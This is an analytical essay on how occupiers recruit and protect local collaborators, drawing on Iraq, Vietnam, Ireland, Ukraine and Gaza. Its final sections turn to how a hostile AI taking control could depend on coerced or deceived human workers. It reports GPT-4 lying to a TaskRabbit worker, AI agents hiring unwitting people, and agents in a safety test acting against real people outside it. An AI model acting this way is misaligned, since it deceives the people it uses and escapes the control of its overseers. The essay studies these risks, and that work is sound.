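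The 50,000 dollars is an assumption, and the result depends on it. A member who counted his death as a loss of 480,000 dollars would only have broken even. American agencies value a life at more than 10 million dollars when they weigh safety rules, and at that value nobody would have taken the job for the wage alone. About 100,000 men did take it, so most of them must have counted the danger as a smaller loss or expected to suffer for refusing.

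The job was also far more dangerous in some places than the national average suggests. The Awakening unit in Jurf ah Sakhr, a farming district south of Baghdad, had about 200 men, and reports recorded 44 deaths there from 2009 to 2011. At the same 50,000 dollars per death, the risk cost each man about 306 dollars a month, slightly more than his pay. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the dead may have been sheikhs or supporters outside the unit.

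Leaders faced a much higher risk of attack than ordinary members. Between January 2008 and February 2013 the Islamic State claimed 58 attacks on the Awakening in Jurf, and at least 23 targeted leaders or important sheikhs. Nobody recorded how many leaders there were. If there were 20, and all the other attacks were on ordinary members, a leader had about an even chance of being attacked within three years, compared with about one in nine for an ordinary member. But leaders also had more to gain, since many kept part of their men's wages.

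The penalty for refusing can come from either side. Kalyvas and Kocher, in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, argue that staying out of a war can be as dangerous as joining in. In France the threat was forced labour in Germany. Using court records, the historian Paul Jankowski found that between a quarter and a third of the miliciens he studied had joined to escape it, some on the day their summons arrived. He found that only about one in twenty had joined out of conviction. In Anbar the threat came from al-Qaeda, which was already killing tribesmen and taking over their businesses. When insurgents mistreat people who have stayed neutral, they raise $R$ and so help the occupier recruit.

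Insurgents may punish a man who is already serving even after he leaves, so quitting may remove only part of the danger. Using the Jurf figure, a member who expected to be safe after resigning would have escaped 306 dollars' worth of danger a month, while one who expected half of it to follow him would have escaped only 153. Either would have given up a 300-dollar wage. Attacks can therefore deter new recruits while trapping existing members, as they trapped much of the Milice in 1944.

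### Control and information

Insurgents have to know who the collaborators are before they can punish them. Kalyvas argues in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* that they learn this mainly from other civilians, who talk to whichever side holds the area, largely regardless of which side they preferred before the war. In February 1949, during the Greek Civil War, a British military attaché reported that villagers in the Peloponnese were surly for the first few days after government troops arrived, but became helpful, above all with information, once they saw that the troops meant to stay. In Vietnam, many peasants whom the government had forced into refugee camps came to sympathise with the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, but most of them still cooperated with the officials who ran the camps.

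Kalyvas's control–collaboration model turns this into predictions about where each side will kill. Suppose a villager secretly helps the side that does not control his village, gaining 10 if he gets away with it and losing 100 if the controlling side catches him. Helping is worthwhile only if he thinks the chance of being caught is below one in eleven. That chance rises with the controlling side's power over the village, so secret helpers are rare where one side has full control and common where its control is weak.

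A villager who denounces a neighbour takes another kind of risk, because the neighbour's family can denounce him to the other side. In one illustration, Kalyvas sets the satisfaction of removing a rival at 33 and the harm of one's own death at 100, so the villager talks only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below a third. Supporters of a dominant side can talk safely, since the neighbour's family has nobody strong enough to go to. Where the two sides are evenly matched, both families can retaliate, so both keep quiet.

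An armed group has the most to gain from selective violence in places it controls mostly but not completely. Once its control is complete, it has few enemies left to find, and most accusations are false. It has many enemies in places where control is evenly split, but nobody there will name them.

| Who controls the area | Denunciations | Selective violence | Indiscriminate violence |
|---|---|---|---|
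| Occupier, fully | Mostly false | Little | By insurgents, if at all |
| Occupier, mostly | To the occupier | By the occupier | Some, by insurgents |
| Both equally | Few | Little | Little |
| Insurgents, mostly | To the insurgents | By the insurgents | Some, by the occupier |
| Insurgents, fully | Mostly false | Little | By the occupier, if at all |

Local people who help the occupier should thus face the most danger from selective attack where the insurgents are stronger but the occupier can still send patrols. An occupier creates these conditions when it pushes into insurgent territory and starts recruiting there.

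In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, Kalyvas and Kocher (2009) tested the model with American ratings of control in each hamlet. The Viet Cong killed selectively far more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in those they fully controlled, those that were evenly contested or those the government dominated. The government and the Americans bombed and shelled most heavily where the Viet Cong had full control.

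Other wars fit the model less well. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012), a review of this research, describes a study of the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, where right-wing paramilitaries killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, using information from guerrillas who had changed sides. Israel was likewise more likely to use selective violence in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. A side with defectors or much greater resources seems to depend less on civilians for information. Few insurgents have such resources, so the model probably describes their violence better than an occupier's.

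Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) restate the argument in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* as a single inequality. Let $a$ be a group's control of a place, from 0 to 1, which is also its chance of correctly identifying someone who helps the enemy. Let $r$ be what a disloyal villager gains by helping the enemy, on a scale where his own death costs him 1. Let $s$ be the harm that his help does to the group, and $c$ the price the group pays for killing an innocent person. Killing happens only while

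$$\frac{c}{s+c} < a < \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The group does not kill below the lower limit, because it is too likely to get the wrong person, or above the upper limit, because nobody there dares to help the enemy. If $r$ and $s$ are both 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1, the group kills where its control is between 17 and 33 per cent. If people come to hate the group enough to raise $r$ to 1, the upper limit rises to 50 per cent, and the group has to kill in places where a threat used to be enough.

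Kikuta and colleagues also question studies, including Kalyvas's, that compare villages under different degrees of control. They argue that an armed group can fight for a whole district instead of sharing it, and that the groups that settle for a share tend to be those for which killing civilians works well. If so, these studies overstate how much violence partial control itself causes.

### Killing the wrong people

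Insurgents often kill people who have done nothing for the occupier. Peter Hart, a historian of the Irish revolution, compared the IRA's killings with British intelligence records for 1916–23. He concluded that most of the people the IRA shot as informers had never informed, and that the IRA never suspected most of the real informers. Other historians think the IRA was better informed than Hart allows. In 1921, British intelligence came to much the same view as Hart, yet still judged the campaign against informers highly effective.

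Kalyvas attributes this to the secrecy of informing, which limits what neighbours can know. When insurgents kill someone as a traitor, people who believe the insurgents have informants in the village tend to assume the victim was guilty. An Algerian recalled thinking that the dead must have been traitors because the FLN had executed them.

Attacks on collaborators stop deterring others when the choice of victims looks arbitrary, because obeying the insurgents no longer keeps people safe. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* argues that armed groups still resort to indiscriminate violence because it takes much less effort than finding out who is guilty.

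### Anbar in 2006 and 2007

Recruiting local defenders can provoke attacks on their community. Clayton and Thomson (2014), in *The Enemy of my Enemy is my Friend*, compared monthly deaths in Anbar before and after May 2006, when they say the tribes began to change sides. Insurgents killed an average of 27 Iraqis a month there before that date and 52 a month between May and September 2006. Coalition deaths rose only from 29 a month to 31. In the following period coalition deaths fell to 17 a month, while insurgents killed more than 100 Iraqis a month in the first half of 2007, including 212 in May.

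Clayton and Thomson infer that insurgents shifted their violence from the occupier to the people joining it. They concede that the American surge overlapped with these events and that the figures do not show why insurgents attacked anyone. The evidence for the first jump is also only four months of highly variable data, and the peak came well after they had predicted. Their inference is therefore plausible for 2007 but weaker for 2006, when attacks on Americans continued at the old rate.

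Clayton and Thomson quote an American Special Forces manual from 2003, later leaked, that anticipated such attacks. According to the manual, when a village forms a self-defence force, the insurgents "have no choice" but to attack it as a lesson to other villages, and so end up killing the people they are supposed to be liberating. The manual presents this as an advantage. The villagers suffer most of the harm, and a commander who has read the manual knows this before recruiting them. Clayton and Thomson call the strategy ethically complex, though they hold the insurgents responsible for the killings.

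In 2006 al-Qaeda's killings in Anbar first suppressed local opposition and then provoked it. Killings in January broke up the Anbar People's Council. That summer al-Qaeda murdered a sheikh in Ramadi who had helped the Americans to recruit, and mutilated his body to frighten others. In response, the sheikhs around Abd al-Sattar Abu Risha openly organised against al-Qaeda, in a movement that became known as the Awakening. When al-Qaeda then attacked the Albu Soda tribe, American aircraft helped the tribe to fight it off, and other tribes joined the movement faster than the Americans could handle. One tribal leader said that about 37 of his relatives and tribesmen had died since he began fighting al-Qaeda in 2005.

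Al-Qaeda had raised both $P$ and $R$ in the participation condition, since refusing no longer kept a tribe safe. American protection, which the earlier attempts had lacked, then reduced $P$ without reducing $R$.

### The Islamic State's campaign against the Awakening

From 2008 the Islamic State of Iraq, as al-Qaeda in Iraq and its allies now called themselves, returned to these targets. One of its slogans, which Whiteside later used as a title, was nine bullets for the traitors and one for the enemy. In Jurf ah Sakhr the group attacked American troops only twice in four years, both times in early 2008.

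Whiteside (2016) counted 2,313 deaths among Awakening members from 2007 to 2013. There were 677 deaths in 2008, between 204 and 262 a year from 2009 to 2012, and 546 in 2013. To find out who was responsible, he compared press reports in four places with the Islamic State's claims.

| Place | Population | Awakening deaths in press reports, 2007–13 | Deaths claimed by the Islamic State | Claimed attacks | Named victims (leaders among them) |
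|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurf ah Sakhr | 80,000 | 55 | 46 | 58 | 26 (23) |
| Garma | 116,000 | 44 | 46 | 25 | 9 (9) |
| Baqubah | 220,000 | 312 | 153 | 152 | 76 (73) |
| Mosul | 2,000,000 | 4 | 7 | 15 | 7 (7) |

In Jurf the Islamic State's claims match the press reports fairly well from year to year, except in 2009 and 2013. In Garma only the totals match. The Islamic State claimed 25 deaths there in 2008, when the press reported four, and 11 in 2013, when the press reported 31. For Baqubah, Whiteside lacked the movement's reports for 32 months, and Shia militias that also had reason to attack the Awakening were active in the area. Mosul never had an Awakening, so there were almost no members there to kill. Nearly all the named victims were leaders, partly because reports are more likely to name a sheikh than a guard.

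The best evidence of what the killings achieved comes from Jurf. Its Awakening leader, Sabah al-Janabi, survived two attempts on his life and fled Iraq by the end of 2011. The Islamic State then turned to the army and police, who had lost their informants. The attacks it claimed on all targets rose from 45 in 2011 to 69 in 2013, and the deaths it claimed rose from 23 to 64. But American troops left the district in the same months as Sabah, and the Islamic State was growing all over Iraq.

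Many writers instead blame Prime Minister Maliki, whose government paid the men late, gave them few jobs and arrested some of their leaders. Whiteside rejects this as the main cause, but in his own cases both insurgent attacks and the government's treatment of the men played a part. Sabah left partly because the Iraqi security forces no longer trusted him. In Baqubah in 2010, insurgents threatened members and the government sometimes arrested them.

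The national figures also make it hard to blame the Awakening's collapse on killings alone. The Awakening was still a working force at the end of 2008, but much of it fell apart between 2009 and 2012, when it lost less than two-fifths as many men a year as in 2008. Losing 250 men a year would not empty a force of tens of thousands unless the dead were leaders who could not be replaced, or the other men already had reasons to leave. Both seem to have been true. Baghdad made the job less worth keeping just as the Islamic State was killing the men who held the units together.

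### The Viet Cong and the village chiefs

Whiteside compares this campaign with one in South Vietnam, where the government of Ngo Dinh Diem had crippled the communist networks in the countryside by 1958. In one village it had arrested all 20 party members. The communist leaders in Hanoi were not ready for open war in the South, and approved a campaign against "traitors" instead. From 1959 the communists killed village chiefs and schoolteachers, sometimes with their wives and children.

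The Vietnamese communist party wanted to keep the government out of the villages so that its own committees could collect taxes, recruit and take up grievances over land. Party officials approved each killing as a political act. Even so, the Chinese communists thought their Vietnamese allies relied too much on terror.

The campaign cut off much of Saigon's information. In the Mekong Delta, as Kalyvas recounts from other historians' work, the government could no longer protect its informers, and people who had informed for money or for revenge on the communists no longer thought it worth the danger. Many others in the province of Long An had favoured the communists but feared arrest, and joined them once the village informers were gone. Much of this depended on Saigon's weakness in the countryside, and the same killings would have achieved less in villages with troops stationed nearby.

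### Amnesty

Killing collaborators gives the survivors a grievance and leaves frightened recruits no safe way to quit. From 2008 the Islamic State of Iraq therefore also offered to forgive Awakening members who repented. The policy was controversial within the movement, and the group's chief legal official went to Pakistan and complained to al-Qaeda's leaders that commanders in Iraq were pardoning criminals.

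The movement also set up an office to court the tribes it had once ignored. In autumn 2009 its envoy brought gifts to a sheikh in Jurf, who pledged his loyalty and told the envoy three times that the movement should choose its targets for quality over quantity. In 2011 the movement's spokesman asked Awakening members how long they meant to live in fear. In July 2012 its new leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, publicly called on people whose chiefs had misled them to repent, and swore that they would not be harmed.

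The threat made the offer of a pardon more attractive, because a pardon is worth little to someone who feels safe. The offer also gave the Islamic State a reason to spare ordinary Sahwa members, whom it hoped to recruit, and to concentrate on their leaders. *Nine Bullets for the Traitors, One for the Enemy* (Whiteside 2018) describes a decade of propaganda that turned the word Sahwa into an insult meaning a traitor to the Sunnis. This increased the stigma of serving for men whom the movement could not reach.

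Insurgents may also have reason to break a promise of pardon once they have won, as they did in the 1962 reprisals against the harkis. After taking Mosul in 2014, the Islamic State let former policemen register as repentant, but it later killed many former policemen, including some who had registered. The Kurdish amnesty of 1991 was easier to believe because the commanders who accepted it kept their men and weapons.

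### The boycott of the Irish police

Insurgents can also punish collaborators by getting their neighbours to shun them. In April 1919 the Dáil, the parliament Irish republicans set up after winning most of Ireland's seats in the 1918 election, called on the public to ostracise the Royal Irish Constabulary. Most constables were Irish Catholics who lived in small barracks and bought their food in local shops. Shopkeepers refused to serve them, neighbours stopped speaking to them and their families, and for much of 1920 railway workers refused to carry armed police. Constables sometimes had to take food by force.

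The IRA threatened people who ignored the boycott and killed about 400 police over the whole war. But it killed only about 15 in 1919, when the police were already struggling to recruit. More than a thousand police resigned in 1920. Shootings also rose sharply that year, so it is impossible to say how many left because of the boycott alone.

Britain filled the gaps in the police with former soldiers, most of them from Britain, who became known as the Black and Tans and the Auxiliaries. They did not depend on the goodwill of Irish villagers, but they did not know them either. The boycott had therefore helped to replace policemen who knew their districts with men who faced the full identification problem. The new men burned shops, creameries and part of Cork city in reprisal for attacks, which turned more people against British rule.

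### Occupied Ukraine and Gaza

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the mayor of Bucha, near Kyiv, said that locals had given Russian troops the names and addresses of pro-Ukrainian activists and officials. In *Civilian Collaboration and Reprisals Behind Ukraine's Front Lines*, Edwards connects reports like this one with Kalyvas's model, in which people denounce their neighbours more readily as an occupier's control grows and the risk of retaliation falls. Edwards adds another motive from the Spanish Civil War, in which local politicians used an army to get rid of their rivals. Fewer denunciations would not necessarily save lives, since an army that lacks names may kill indiscriminately.

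Ukrainian partisans and intelligence services have killed dozens of Russian-appointed officials and policemen. Many of the early attacks came around Kherson in the summer of 2022, when Ukraine was preparing to retake the city. Several appointees died, others left, and Russia brought in officials from its own regions. In June 2022, Edwards warned that revenge might follow wherever territory changed hands again. The attacks are effective mainly when people expect the front to move. They have not weakened Russia's control of the areas it still holds, where its security services are strong and many pro-Ukrainian residents have left.

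In June 2025 Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that Israel was supporting armed clans in Gaza against Hamas, the Islamist movement that had governed the territory since 2007. The best-known group was the Popular Forces in eastern Rafah, led by Yasser Abu Shabab, whom aid workers and Hamas accused of looting relief convoys. His family disowned him, and Hamas ordered him to surrender for trial.

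A ceasefire began on 10 October 2025, and Israeli troops withdrew to a line that left them holding about half of Gaza. Within days Hamas fighters fought a powerful clan in Gaza City and publicly executed several men they accused of collaborating. At the same time, Hamas offered amnesty to gang members who had not killed anyone. Abu Shabab died that December, apparently in a quarrel among local families rather than in a Hamas attack, and his deputy, Ghassan al-Duhaini, took over.

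By early 2026 several such groups were operating, nearly all from the Israeli side of the line. They could raid across it but had little hope of governing anyone there. The executions probably discouraged people on the Hamas side from working with them, though people there could not safely tell pollsters so. The groups' prospects depend on Israel staying. When it left southern Lebanon in May 2000, the militia it had supported there collapsed within days, and about 6,000 members and relatives fled to Israel.

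### Collaborators under the law of war

The law of war has no category of collaborator, so whether someone is a lawful target depends on what they do. Members of an armed militia who fight for the occupier are lawful targets while the fighting lasts, although a government can usually still try an insurgent for murder if he kills one. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in hostilities. This protection covers teachers and tax clerks, even if the occupier pays them, and generally covers policemen on ordinary duties. Informers are harder to classify. Under guidance that the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009, passing on a target's position for a particular attack is direct participation, but general support for the war effort is not.

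A prisoner is protected whatever he did before his capture. Article 3, common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, binds insurgents as well as governments in a civil war. It forbids them to murder people in their hands, or to execute anyone without a fair trial by a regular court. The rules for wars between states contain similar bans. The killing of village chiefs' families in Vietnam and the street executions in Gaza were plainly unlawful under these rules.

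The Fourth Geneva Convention also forbids an occupier to force people into its armed or auxiliary forces, or to use pressure or propaganda to get volunteers. An occupier that raises $R$ in the participation condition to fill its militias is therefore breaking the law. An occupier may require adults to do some kinds of work, such as running public utilities or feeding the population, but it may not punish an official who resigns for reasons of conscience.

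A government that recovers its territory may try its own citizens for helping the enemy. Ukraine made collaboration a separate crime in March 2022, and its prosecutors have since opened thousands of cases, including against teachers who followed the Russian curriculum and people who joined the occupation's police. United Nations monitors have objected that the law is broad enough to punish people for work that the Geneva Convention allows an occupier to demand, such as keeping the water running.

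## What an AI in control would still need people for

The Geneva Convention allows an occupier to require people to keep the water running. An AI occupier might want that kind of work from people long after it needed little else from them. Human occupiers recruited local people for information, manpower, administration and a show of consent. An AI with access to a country's phones and files would probably need fewer informers and hardly any clerks, but people would still have to replace damaged transformers after a storm.

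### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a milestone she called a completely self-sufficient AI population. The population consists of AI systems and whatever keeps them running, such as chips, power plants, factories and robots. It is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. A hostile AI that killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency would also be killing itself. Ruling people would require less self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold power securely while still depending on people for important physical tasks, and manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked.

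Cotra divides the work into survival, which requires constant repair, and growth, which eventually requires more chips and power. The table sorts the main jobs by how soon an AI occupier would notice that they had stopped. The last column is a rough judgement and does not come from her.

| Work | What people do | When a stoppage would start to hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Power and grid repair | Run plants, replace lines and transformers | Hours to weeks |
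| Transport | Load and unload vehicles, deliver fuel and spare parts | Days to weeks |
| Upkeep of robots and data centres | Replace motors, batteries, pumps and failed servers | Days to months |
| Mining | Extract fuel, metals and the very pure quartz used in making chips | Weeks for fuel, months or years for the rest |
| Building | Put up data centres, factories and power stations | Months, and only if the AI wants to grow |
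| Chip plants | Tend, adjust and repair the machines | Years, since chips already installed keep working |

An AI might be clever enough to do all of this and still depend on people because nobody had built the robots it needed. Cotra's definition deliberately covers what AI systems already have in place as well as what they could do. She doubts that the gap between the two will last long, because AI companies and chip makers would rush to automate their own production, and she expects regulation and habit to delay them by a couple of years at most. She also expects a confusing period in which a few people still do odd jobs throughout the system and nobody knows how easily they could be replaced.

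An AI occupier's dependence on people would probably shrink gradually. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra asks how much a sector would produce if all the people left it. Today every major sector would produce nothing, since machines such as combine harvesters do not work on their own. She calls the point at which machines alone could first produce something "adequacy". At "parity", removing the AI would slow a sector down more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

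An AI occupier whose production had only reached adequacy could survive without people but might lose nine-tenths of its output, so it would still have a strong reason to keep them working. Their labor would become worthless to it only at supremacy.

### Ten years or fifty

In 2026 the magazine *Asterisk* published *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

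They first disagreed about how well robots could replace human hands. Lee said that today's humanoid robots can walk and dance but are far worse than people at handling objects, because human hands have many touch sensors and move very precisely. Picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Clara Collier, the moderator, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so there is little data to train a robot on. Others reply that self-driving cars made up for poor vision with radar and lasers, and that robots could similarly make up for poor touch sensing.

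Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software would make existing robots useful almost at once. Lee partly agreed, saying that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if somebody redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Lee's stronger argument is about durability and repair. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Six years earlier, Lee had visited a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunch on a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. They still aren't, and he suspects that the labour of maintaining them is part of the reason.

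If an AI needs $B$ robot bodies at work and each lasts $L$ years, it has to replace $B/L$ of them every year.

| Bodies needed | Each lasts a week | Each lasts a year | Each lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52,000 a year | 1,000 a year | 100 a year |
| 10 million | 520 million a year | 10 million a year | 1 million a year |

Lee said that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could get by with robots that broke every week. The table supports this, since that AI would need 52,000 robots a year, about as many as the world's factories now make. But an AI needing ten million bodies would need 520 million robots a year, between five and six times the world's yearly output of motor vehicles. Repairing broken robots would reduce the number of new ones needed, but something with good hands would have to do the repairs.

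Lee and Cotra also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the skills experienced workers have that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that AI companies would already have trained systems on that knowledge, since chip plants are a bottleneck and automating them would be profitable. Cotra also argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by experiment.

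Under an AI occupier, the engineers would still be living in Taiwan, so their disappearance in Lee's thought experiment is less of an obstacle to ruling than to self-sufficiency. The thought experiment still affects whom the occupier would need. If the AI had the engineers' knowledge, almost any able-bodied person could do their work under its instruction. If it didn't, it would need those particular engineers, much as the French in Indochina needed men with roots in particular villages.

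Both timelines could also be wrong if robots turn out to be the wrong technology. Cotra suggested that a superintelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and direct people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought that enough clever AI would probably find something, but that it could take decades. Neither had much evidence on this, and I don't think anybody does.

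### Thousands or tens of millions

Cotra also asked about a weaker milestone, an AI population kept going by a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. Lee agreed that a society run this way might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, though he was unsure of the figure. He also thought, and hoped, that people would refuse to put up with it.

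The two numbers differ partly because of a misunderstanding. Cotra explained that she was also imagining millions of robot bodies, with people doing the remaining work, as in the most automated factories today. She guessed that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed. So they disagree about how low that number can go before it reaches zero.

Lee thinks the number of people an AI would need can't fall to thousands, because the work is spread across so many places. A machine may do 99 per cent of a job in a Chilean mine, but someone has to be at that mine for the other 1 per cent. The same is true of telephone poles, logging sites and the crawl spaces where technicians run cable. Suppose an AI's supply chain has 100,000 such sites and each needs one person on hand around the clock. With three shifts a day, that takes 300,000 people, not counting cover for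 days off. Cotra's figure of thousands would require far fewer sites, or robots good enough that one person could look after a hundred sites and travel between them.

The number of people an AI would need also depends on how much of the economy it keeps running. An AI that kept only chips, power and their suppliers would need fewer sites, but Collier pointed out that these are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. The workers would also need food, medicine and housing, and neither Cotra nor Lee said whether their figures included the people who provide these. Cotra wants someone to map the whole system, count the people it needs, and track that number as it shrinks. She thinks it matters a great deal whether the answer is a million or a thousand, because if the number is low, a few thousand coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover.

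### People as the hands

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies how advanced AI could change the world, describes three stages of very fast industrial growth. In the first, AI directs human labour. Fully automatic robot factories come second, and machines built at the scale of atoms come third. The first stage needs only better thinking, so it could start before good robots exist. Workers would wear phones or other sensors, and an AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time, and coordinate large projects by following everyone at once.

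Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Average workers come close to the best ones | About 2 times |
| Average firms come close to the best-run ones | About 3 times |
| Office workers whose thinking is no longer useful move to manual work | About 2 times |
| All three multiplied | 12 times, rounded to 10 |

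Together, the first two gains would let one worker produce as much as six do now. If the AI population needs around 30 million people today, an AI occupier that achieved those gains would need about five million for the same work. That is still a thousand times Cotra's lowest figures.

I expect smaller gains than Forethought does, particularly for an occupier. Forethought calls its methods rough. Some of the best firms' advantage comes from better machines, which an earpiece doesn't supply. They are also well run partly because they hire better workers, so the first two factors overlap. People also have to want to follow the advice. A worker who resents his employer can follow instructions to the letter when he knows they are wrong, and the AI would have to notice. Constant filming would make this easier for the AI than it was for an American officer who drove past his Iraqi guards once a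 day.

The third gain assumes that a great many people can no longer get paid for mental work and need other jobs. Poverty drew more Algerians into French service than conviction did, and an AI occupier might likewise find hiring easier if its own rise had made people poor.

Cotra and Lee disagree largely about how long this stage would last. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that AI systems better than any human expert at remote work would probably arrive in the early 2030s, and could then use human labour to build robots for themselves. She thought they might be able to run and repair the factories that make their chips themselves within a year or two. Lee thinks they might need people for decades. On Cotra's timeline, an AI occupier might need its workers' cooperation only briefly, and could make them promises that it would not have to keep for long.

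### How many humanoid robots there are

Factories shipped more humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 than ever before, but counts differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three of them. The market researcher IDC has a fourth, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a fifth, from a Chinese industry committee.

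| Who counted | Humanoid robots shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | More than 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 (China) | More than 40,000 from China, 97 per cent of the world total |

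The two Chinese industry bodies have an interest in reporting a high number, but even IDC's figures differ between reports. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, gives China nearly all of the market, while TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives it just over 19,000 robots. That implies a world total of about 24,400, so the two reports agree on the size of the market but not on China's share. Either way, China makes most of the world's humanoid robots, and an AI that wanted bodies quickly would need Chinese factories.

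IDC's total has grown more than fivefold in a year, and Counterpoint's nearly fourfold. If output is 50,000 in 2026 and doubles every year, the total ever built would pass ten million in 2033. But if each robot lasted only a week, factories could not keep ten million at work before 2040. Durability would then add about seven years in Lee's favor, a substantial delay but less than the gap between his forecast and Cotra's. The rest of the gap comes from whether the robots can do the work at all.

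Shipment counts are little guide to how useful humanoid robots are. Cotra herself said that they were not very useful yet. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports growing use in factories, but a robot bought for a trial counts the same as one that replaces a worker. Lee expects most automation to come from simpler machines bolted to the floor, with a person carrying parts to them, and would take a surge in humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong. A fivefold rise in a year is at least some evidence against him, though he would probably first want to know how many of the robots still work.

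### Hiring

A human proxy is a person who carries out an AI's aims, whether willingly, for pay, under coercion or unknowingly. AI systems have already got help from people in several of these ways, though none of those systems held power over anyone.

In the best-known early case, from 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether OpenAI's then-unreleased model GPT-4 could acquire resources on its own. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

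GPT-4 wrote that lie without anyone telling it to. But the researchers had given it hints and carried out its actions on the website, and it could not have completed the task alone. The test showed that a person will do a small paid job for an AI without knowing that an AI is behind it, which is about the most minimal form of recruitment.

By 2026 AI agents could hire people without pretending to be human. RentAHuman, a website that opened that February, let AI agents post paid tasks for people and hold the payment in escrow. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reported in July that more than 776,000 people had signed up, according to the platform's own figures. RentAHuman's home page advertises over 787,000 profiles.

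There was much less work for the people AI agents could hire. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. The typical pay was $25, and half of the tasks had at least 29 applicants, but requesters had filled almost none of the roughly 12,000 places on offer. When a WIRED reporter offered his services for $5 an hour, no bot contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He applied to deliver flowers to Anthropic for an AI start-up, a marketing stunt with people behind it, and when he hesitated an agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

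About a third of the tasks (99) had come through channels built for software. That doesn't prove an AI wrote them, since a person can use the same channels, but some look automatic. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system paid people to telephone a public library and send the answers back to a computer program. A third account asked for a designer to make a robot shell, writing "I need a body", and 31 people applied.

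Mehta and Deshkumar were mainly worried about abuse. Some tasks involved opening accounts in bulk, and one involved impersonating another person in job interviews and daily meetings. The site labelled the requester as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including every task from the software channels, so a worker could not tell who the employer was. Their evidence of misuse points mostly to human fraudsters. They found inconclusive signs of agents acting beyond what their owners intended, and no case of an outsider hijacking an agent.

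YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, studied 779 tasks from the end of May. By then the site labelled some requesters as agents or bots, and 75 per cent of their tasks required action in the physical world, against 45 per cent of tasks from requesters labelled human. The requesters labelled agents or bots also asked more often for photographs and repeated checks. This is roughly what one would expect of an employer with no body, which needs somebody else to go and look, and to prove that they went. But only 72 tasks carried the agent or bot label, they came from just 20 names, and nobody had verified that an AI was behind them. Two rival sites were almost empty.

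An AI with hostile aims could use such a market to recruit people who had no idea what they were helping with, since each task might look harmless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, therefore argues that filters need to check combinations of tasks. It also warns that the early findings need repeating on other platforms before anyone can say how common abuse is. Simple filters would already help. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules that caught 51 abusive tasks with one false alarm, although a careful requester could have reworded the tasks to get past the rules.

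The market so far shows that willing people are easy to find. But an AI occupier would need electricians who turned up every day for years, and nobody on RentAHuman has shown that an AI can keep a workforce like that. The company has tried something closer to it, saying on the site of its investor, Y Combinator, that it has used the service to run a laundromat under AI management. It also pays people to film their household chores, to train robots in the physical work that still requires people.

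### Invented people

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests what advanced models can do, gave AI agents a simulated computer network to break into. It left them free to use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the test, and that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions.

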